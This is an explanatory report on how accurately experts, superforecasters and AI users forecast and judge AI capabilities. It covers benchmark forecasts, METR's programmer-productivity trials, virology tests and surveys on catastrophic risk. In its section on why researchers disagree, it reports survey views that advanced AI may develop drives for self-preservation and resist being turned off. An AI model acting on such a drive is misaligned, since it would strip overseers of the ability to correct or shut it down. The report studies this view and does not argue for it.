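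In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

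A reader replied that the score came from just 15 problems. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that no model had solved before.

A score of five out of fifteen is an imprecise measure of a model's ability. A model that can solve 14% of such problems will get at least five out of fifteen about 5% of the time. If ten equally good models each try the set independently, at least one will score that high about 39% of the time. This matters because the question was about the best score of any model. The experts' forecast was still too low, because the institute says the answer can no longer be below 33%. But with only 15 problems, the miss is much weaker evidence that they misjudged the models' abilities than it would be with 300.

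Superforecasters on the panel mostly make forecasts similar to the experts'. When the two groups differ, the experts usually expect more progress, as they did in 2022. Forecasts also vary widely within each group. A quarter of the superforecasters expected scores of at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030.

### A survey that came closer

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast the following year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 60 reported more than five years of it.

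| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
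| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which some of the scores more than doubled. The respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and faulty tests in the benchmark may be part of the reason. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had checked 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. The problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model could have scored 88% only by passing some tests that reject correct answers.

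Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is roughly what good calibration would produce. On revenue, only 58% did. These percentages are weaker evidence of calibration than the number of respondents suggests, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so one surprise could make a hundred ranges wrong at once.

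The respondents were less accurate in forecasting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Together, the three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

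This group may have forecast benchmarks so much better than the participants of 2022 partly because of who chose to take part. People who read a newsletter about AI progress know the latest scores and tend to expect fast improvement. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When progress is fast, optimism alone can make such a group look skilled. Within the group, however, those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks very slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, and the difference could easily be chance.

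They also forecast only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast up to almost three years ahead. A longer horizon can increase the error. If someone expects a quantity to double each year and it triples, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three. However, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), a study of an earlier tournament, found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead.

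The respondents' use of recent scores probably mattered more. The survey listed the current best result for each benchmark, and many people extrapolated from it. Timing also helped, because OpenAI announced o3's jump on FrontierMath while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 points too low on that benchmark, and people who answered after it were about 10 points too high. The median of 40% was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

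The group's forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI thinks some people reasoned from how difficult the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores that might alarm the public.

Extending the trend would have underestimated revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the true figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. These forecasters were probably among the most enthusiastic about AI, yet they predicted only about half of the actual revenue.

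Nobody has compared senior AI researchers with these mostly junior volunteers on the same questions. But the survey shows that people without long careers in the field can forecast benchmark scores well a year ahead if they follow them closely.

### Earlier contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, began organising contests to forecast benchmark scores in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best score was about 50%. The same review says that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters.

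Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that he and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus were the best calibrated, while the forecasts from superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, were too low by the widest margin.

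This fits the 2022 tournament, in which specialists also did better than superforecasters on AI. But Steinhardt is only one specialist, and he had just watched a group of forecasters underestimate the same benchmarks. The Metaculus crowd did about as well without his training. Kahneman and Klein thought a good judge needs quick, clear feedback, and such feedback on the previous year's forecasts may have helped Steinhardt more than his professorship did.

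The claim that people underestimate AI is well supported for benchmark scores between about 2019 and 2023, but much less so for everything else. Prieto examined 69 questions from a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The crowd's forecasts were too low for benchmarks, too high for computing power and the number of research papers, and not clearly biased in either direction overall. They were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers. Some of the questions were only loosely related to AI, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

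### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Surveys of AI researchers go back further than the tournaments, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a hit song or winning at poker. In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked 32 of these tasks. It judged that AI had managed 10, close to the nine or so implied by the researchers' answers, and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

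The researchers got the overall pace about right but were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same probability of 31% would also have scored 0.21, though nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right number. Six of the 24 tasks the researchers had given a probability below 50% arrived in time, as did four of the other eight. By these counts, a forecast below 50% had a likelihood ratio of about 0.73, making it weaker evidence than a dismissal from the imaginary critic A, whose ratio was 0.63.

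The score also depends on some debatable judgments. Rethink Priorities' author first counted StarCraft II as a success because an AI program had reached the level of top human players, but changed his mind after a reader pointed out that the program had not reliably beaten the very best players. His method also rounded most of the researchers' probabilities down, which probably made their score look a little worse than it was.

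The researchers were most doubtful about four tasks, giving each less than a 10% chance within the period. None of the four had happened by February 2023, six years after the forecast, so their doubts looked justified. One task was matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The researchers gave this an even chance by 2051, but in November 2025, more than 25 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper.

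When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the forecasts were worse. A reader who examined the new data complained that researchers still thought several tasks were about five years away, when ChatGPT could do them a few months later. They did the same for at least one task that AI had clearly managed before the survey came out. The reader concluded that the first group had probably been lucky. That may be too harsh, but one good set of forecasts followed by one bad set is weak evidence that researchers forecast well.

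### Do experts and amateurs even predict different things?

For years, the most quoted finding about AI predictions was that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's. It came from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), which used 257 published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also saw no real difference between recent predictions and old ones that had already failed.

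Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the published data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had thought one column identified the experts, but it recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of several methods. They accepted her correction.

Even a correct comparison would have shown only whether the two groups made similar forecasts, not whether those forecasts were accurate. Most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived, so most of the forecasts couldn't yet be checked.

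### The same question in different words

Researchers' answers about the distant future change a great deal with the wording of the question. In the 2016 survey, some people were asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was in 40 years. Others were asked for the probability of such machines within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, rather than the 50% implied by the first group's answer.

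The wording of the question also affected forecasts for some of the smaller tasks. The researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years when asked for a date, but only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely it was within ten years. Rethink Priorities looked at ten of the tasks and found that asking about a fixed number of years made people more doubtful about five, less doubtful about two, and made no difference for the other three.

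The gap is larger when two questions describe nearly the same achievement. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it's hard to see why the second date is 69 years later. Depending on which question it cited, a newspaper could report that researchers expect human-level AI within a generation or that they don't expect it this century.

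The participants in the 2022 tournament had similar trouble. Hadshar reports that in the survey afterwards, the median AI specialist gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but the median for the same event by 2100 was 5%. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so a consistent forecaster can't give the later date a lower chance. If all 23 specialists had been consistent, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high as the median for 2070, so at least some of them contradicted themselves.

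People who give inconsistent answers about 2070 probably have no settled opinion about it. They may work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A statement like "the median AI researcher thinks there is a 10% chance" is therefore less informative than it seems, and comparing two surveys requires knowing exactly what each one asked. This doesn't count against a researcher who has spent months on a forecast.

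### Accuracy and views about the long run

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 questions about the next few years and their estimates of risks over the next seventy-five was close to zero. This was true for every long-run risk the institute examined. It found no pattern of agreement among the best short-run forecasters that a reader could use to judge whether AI will lead to catastrophe.

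The most accurate participants included both people who were very worried and people who were hardly worried at all, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks gives almost no help in deciding whom to believe about the year 2100. Neither side can fairly cite its short-run record as support, and critics can't dismiss the worried side as bad forecasters.

The result doesn't show that everyone's long-run opinion is equally good. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and with so few questions, luck greatly affects who appears accurate. That would hide a weak connection even if one exists. Short-run and long-run forecasting may also require different skills. Someone can be excellent at extending a trend by two years and have no special insight into how fifty years of that trend would change a society.

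The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion, since respondents with short and long timelines were about equally accurate. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers. In that case, no benchmark result will show which of them is right.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five specialists 9%. If he says so, the specialists will score better again, but the answer will depend on how he uses a disputed term.

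### AI systems as forecasters

By mid-2026, the best AI forecasting systems were roughly as accurate as skilled people on some tests, which cover politics, economics and many other subjects. One is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for this comparison in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done since. It planned a new round for the autumn.

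Metaculus had people and programs forecast the same events at the same time. In the spring of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best programs on 99 questions by 1.25 points, which was within the margin of error, compared with 20 points a year earlier. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual program. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, another Metaculus review, also puts the professionals ahead of individual programs.

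Many of these systems can see the odds on betting and forecasting sites, so part of their accuracy may come from the people who set those odds. *The Copier Line* examined 527 entries on ForecastBench and found none that had demonstrably beaten the market price it was shown. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment objects that a system tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.

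## Do people who know more about AI judge present systems better?

A few studies have compared people's beliefs about today's AI with a measured result, and in those studies people who knew more about AI did no better than others. Judging an existing system should be easier than forecasting next year's, because anyone with access can give it a task and look at the answer. But many questions about present systems take more than that to answer. For example, a manager can't tell from one impressive demonstration whether AI makes her programmers faster.

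### Sixteen programmers and a coin toss

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of how AI affects experienced programmers' productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers completed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve). The jobs took about two hours each, and the programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average.

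Before each job, the programmers predicted how long it would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. If they had chosen, they would probably have used AI on the jobs that suited it, which would have made the comparison unfair. When they were allowed AI, they could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

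METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the result. It gave them detailed information about the projects and the design, and paid them more for closer guesses. The table converts each group's average answer into minutes, for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
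| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' own forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made these programmers about 19% slower. The confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% slower, but every group had expected AI to save time.

Knowing about machine learning doesn't seem to have helped, since the specialists and the economists gave almost the same answer. They had some evidence for their optimism, because earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But the 56% came from an experiment in which people wrote a very basic web server from scratch, while METR's programmers were working on projects they already knew very well, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Someone who has spent years maintaining old software might have judged that difference better than someone who trains models.

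The 54 specialists were also all predicting the same number, so their shared error doesn't show that machine-learning specialists usually expect too much.

The programmers' own mistake is harder to explain, because they still believed after the trial that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They generally judged their work reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between how long they expected a job to take and how long it took, both with AI and without. Programmers find out every day how long a job took, so their time estimates meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick, clear feedback. Their judgements of how much time AI saves don't meet it, because they never find out how long the same job would have taken the other way.

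Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could be why it felt faster, though the trial wasn't designed to test this.

Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. They found signs that the size of the projects and the programmers' long experience with them contributed to the slowdown, so AI might well help someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

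The choice of jobs may have mattered too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls leaving out important or daunting jobs because the coin might have made him do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended ones, where he thought AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the jobs on which AI was most useful. That limits what the result shows about AI, but it doesn't excuse the programmers' forecasts, which were about the jobs they did submit.

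### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

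The real saving was probably larger, because by then many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) at once and couldn't easily say how long any one job had taken.

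METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, so it is outdated evidence about whether AI helps programmers today. The machine-learning specialists' predictions were still wrong, because METR had asked them about the earlier tools. The follow-up also doesn't change the finding that people can use AI for weeks and be wrong about whether it is saving them time.

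### Virologists expected too little, and then too much

Biologists made the opposite mistake about a written test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. This benchmark tests the ability to identify what has gone wrong in practical laboratory work. Its makers developed the 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

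Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them.

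Although this was a forecast, someone who thinks an achievement is more than five years away when it is only months away has probably misjudged how good the systems already are. Like the mathematicians who looked at FrontierMath, the biologists could better judge how hard the questions were for people than for a model. The superforecasters, who knew less biology, made the same mistake.

The institute later ran a second study in which experts erred in the other direction. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in building a virus, such as keeping human cells alive. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use several AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 people predicted before they knew the outcome.

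| Share of beginners completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast by 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people in one group and four in the other finished all three tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped beginners to do this. With so few successes, it couldn't have detected a small benefit.

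The virologists were further from the truth than the superforecasters, but they didn't expect much more from AI. Their median forecast was ten percentage points higher for the AI group than for the internet group, and the superforecasters' was eight points higher. In relative terms the virologists expected less from AI, because their median rose by a third while the superforecasters' doubled. The virologists' main mistake was to expect nearly a third of beginners to succeed without AI, perhaps because they do such work themselves and no longer notice how hard it is. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant either.

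Answering a question about a failed experiment is a different task from helping a beginner with a pipette, so experts who were wrong about how well AI does one of them had not necessarily made a consistent error about AI in general. The written test alone might have led someone to conclude that biologists are too sceptical about AI, and the laboratory alone that they are too impressed by it.

### From one answer to the next

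Nobody can try a model on everything, so people guess from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In an online survey, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. After collecting 18,972 such examples, they trained a program to predict when people would change their minds, and used its predictions to represent human expectations of eight real models.

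For two questions picked at random, people usually didn't change their estimate. When they did, they seemed to reason about the model much as they would about a person. Someone who can solve a university physics problem can nearly always do primary-school arithmetic, but the model Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic sum. It also worked out which position a footballer had ended up in after several swaps, then got an almost identical question wrong.

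A wrong answer also affected people's expectations more than a right one did. The chance that people would revise their estimate, as calculated by the program, averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This may help explain why silly mistakes, such as GPT-2's trouble with trophies, are so persuasive. If an adult couldn't add one trophy to two, we would be right to expect very little from her in mathematics, but the same inference is much weaker for a language model.

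Better models didn't always match people's expectations better. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people could tell where each would succeed. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, but lowest (0.379) for users who want to be 99% sure. People who had seen it answer well became too confident about its other answers. The best model for the 99% users scored only slightly higher, at 0.392.

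This study did measure accuracy, but it used predicted beliefs rather than those of people who had used each model. It didn't compare people who knew a lot about AI with people who knew little. A specialist who knows how uneven models' abilities are might generalise more carefully or rely too much on the models she knows best.

### Knowledge of AI and the wish to use it

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew more about AI tended to be less willing to use it. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. Students with ten more correct answers were on average about half a point less willing. Most people expect the opposite. When researchers polled four groups, about two-thirds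 or more of each said that people with more knowledge of AI would want to use it more.

Tully and colleagues think AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who believes that judging a joke takes a sense of humour will be amazed when a program does it. This explanation fits their finding that people who knew more about AI were keener on it for tasks that don't seem to need specifically human qualities, such as calculation.

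These studies measured attitudes and behaviour, not how accurately people judge AI, and wanting to use AI isn't the same as having a high opinion of it. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were less interested in using AI but rated it as more capable. So someone who understands the technology may prefer to write her own essays without thinking that AI would write them badly.

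*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people judged their own performance when using AI, rather than the AI itself. In the first study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. On average, they overestimated their score by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident, and their estimates were less accurate. A second study with 452 people found much the same.

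That result depends partly on what "AI literacy" means. Tully and colleagues point out that existing measures tend to record how much people *believe* they know about technology. Someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may well overrate their logic score too, in which case the study would only have shown that people who are overconfident about one ability are overconfident about another. The gap between believed and actual knowledge can be large. The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports that researchers at Monash University wrote a test of how well students understand and use generative AI, and concluded that students overestimate their ability.

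People often cite surveys of experts and the public in these arguments. In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts, most of whom it had found through conference programmes. In the survey, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Nobody can yet check these predictions. People who choose a career in AI probably liked the idea of AI before they knew much about it. Knowledge can't be the only influence, because 63% of the male experts but only 36% of the female experts expected a positive effect.

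### Are people with some training the worst judges?

A popular internet joke shows a bell curve with a simpleton at one end, a sage at the other and an anxious, half-educated person in the middle. In the joke, the simpleton and the sage agree, and the person in the middle is wrong. In the AI version, the simpleton and the sage say that the model is thinking, while the person in the middle insists that it is "just predicting the next word".

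None of these studies has tested this idea. To test it, researchers would need to sort people into at least three levels of knowledge and compare their beliefs about the same system with what it did. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge but not accuracy, METR measured accuracy but had no group of people with only some training, and Vafa and colleagues didn't ask participants what they knew.

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who scored around the 12th percentile on tests in other subjects thought they were around the 62nd. These were the least skilled people, whom the joke presents as wise. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because anyone with a very low score has more room to guess too high than too low. Fernandes and colleagues found that the pattern disappeared when people used AI to solve the problems.

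A later experiment by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning fits the joke better. People learned to diagnose imaginary diseases by guessing and finding out whether they were right. They began without much confidence, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning called this a "beginner's bubble". It suggests that someone who has just taken a course on language models may be too sure of her opinions about AI, though those opinions could as easily be too positive as too negative.

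Tully and colleagues' study of 1,000 people is weak evidence against the joke. Few leading AI researchers answer paid online surveys, so the participants mostly ranged from people who knew almost nothing about AI to people who knew something. If the joke were right, those who knew more should have rated AI's ability lower, but they rated it higher. The evidence is weak because a 17-question test of basic knowledge may not identify the people the joke is about, such as a programmer who has read a few articles about how the models work.

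The expert end of the curve doesn't fit the joke either, because the most accomplished researchers don't agree with one another, let alone with beginners. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, has said many of the things that the joke attributes to the person in the middle. Anyone who finds the joke convincing has already decided which experts count as sages.

Knowing how developers train language models doesn't settle what the models can do, as LeCun's failed prediction about the object on the table showed. Somebody who has just learned how the models are trained may think it does. But that is a bad inference whoever makes it, and nobody has shown that people with a little training in AI make it most often.

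### Does recent use matter more than education?

Perhaps the best judges of AI are people who have recently used the strongest systems, whatever they studied. This would explain why a student who uses a model every day can be right about what it does when a professor is wrong. It also fits the forecasting survey in which mostly junior people who followed benchmark scores closely predicted those scores well a year ahead.

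Knowledge of present systems goes out of date quickly. A programmer who tried AI in the spring of 2025 and gave it up because it wasted her time could have been right then but wrong by the winter. The participant who wrote about METR's first trial found it believable that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but much harder to believe that newer models, which needed far less guidance, would do the same. He thought citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

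But METR's first trial is also the best evidence that using a system isn't enough to judge it well. The programmers had just spent many hours with some of the best tools available, and they were wrong about whether the tools had helped. Those who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and programmers didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, and people who used it more or had used it longer generally reported that it added more value to their work. The survey measured beliefs, so it can't show that the heavy users were right. They might have learned to get more out of AI, or they might use it so much because they were already enthusiastic. About 2% of the people METR emailed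 replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

Some of the answers were too high. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten times as valuable or more. METR could check the published work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value. They work with AI too, and they know about the trial in which programmers misjudged their own speed. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but admits that they may have overreacted to it or may do work that AI helps with less. If the first explanation is right, it helped them to know how people misjudge AI, which a degree in machine learning doesn't necessarily teach.

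How much a person's recent use of AI should count probably depends on the claim. One recent attempt can refute "AI can't do this" if somebody checks the result, and a critic who hasn't tried a current system is in a weak position to make that claim. Supporting the claim "AI makes me faster" requires a comparison with similar work done without AI, and hardly anybody has one.

A programmer could toss a coin before each job to decide whether to use AI, as METR did, but the test would take a long time. Even with 246 jobs, METR's estimate had an uncertainty of nearly 20 percentage points either way. If her jobs varied as much as theirs, her estimate after 20 jobs would be uncertain by about 65 points either way, so she could work for a month and still not know whether AI was saving her time.

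## Why do equally qualified AI researchers disagree?

Equally qualified AI researchers seem to disagree mainly because they bring different assumptions to questions that the evidence doesn't settle. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, for example, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. But Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun has put the chance of such a catastrophe below 1%.

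Researchers might also disagree because they know different things, mean different things by the same words, or are wrong about what their colleagues think. Surveys provide some support for each explanation. But most are about the dangers of future AI, so they are weaker evidence about why people disagree over what current systems can do.

### Do sceptics know less about the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety research.

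Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

The people who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety terms such as "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of those who knew that term well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it.

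The paper's abstract understates how many respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. It gives the share as 21%, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% includes both people who had never heard of it and people who had only heard of it, so the share who had heard of it is at least 37% and probably higher.

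The link between knowing the terms and worrying is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A few safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, they know these terms because of their jobs, and they were much more worried than everybody else. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If those seven scored 2.5 points higher than the other respondents on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, that alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even with no link between knowledge and worry among the rest.

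A stronger link still wouldn't show that knowledge causes worry. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to read about it, and the safety terms come from work by people who take the danger seriously. Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the term for this idea, or only heard of it.

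The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. A sceptic could therefore use the same survey to argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Both arguments assume that people who are familiar with a set of terms are more likely to be right, but nobody can yet say who is right about catastrophe.

Field also tested whether reading an argument would change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes, so this was a weak test.

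### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test in April and May 2023. In its tournament the year before, AI specialists had thought extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters did, and neither group had persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 22 people to spend eight weeks on those arguments.

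Eleven participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%.

The project used *adversarial collaboration*, a method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics read material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

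The sceptics and the concerned group hardly changed their views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously that spring.

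Each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed, though some participants did complain of it. However, most of the sceptics were general forecasters rather than AI specialists, so the project is only indirect evidence about why equally qualified AI researchers disagree.

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anybody's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

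### What the two sides disagreed about

The sceptics, like the other group, thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would take over from people and what would happen then.

| Question | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
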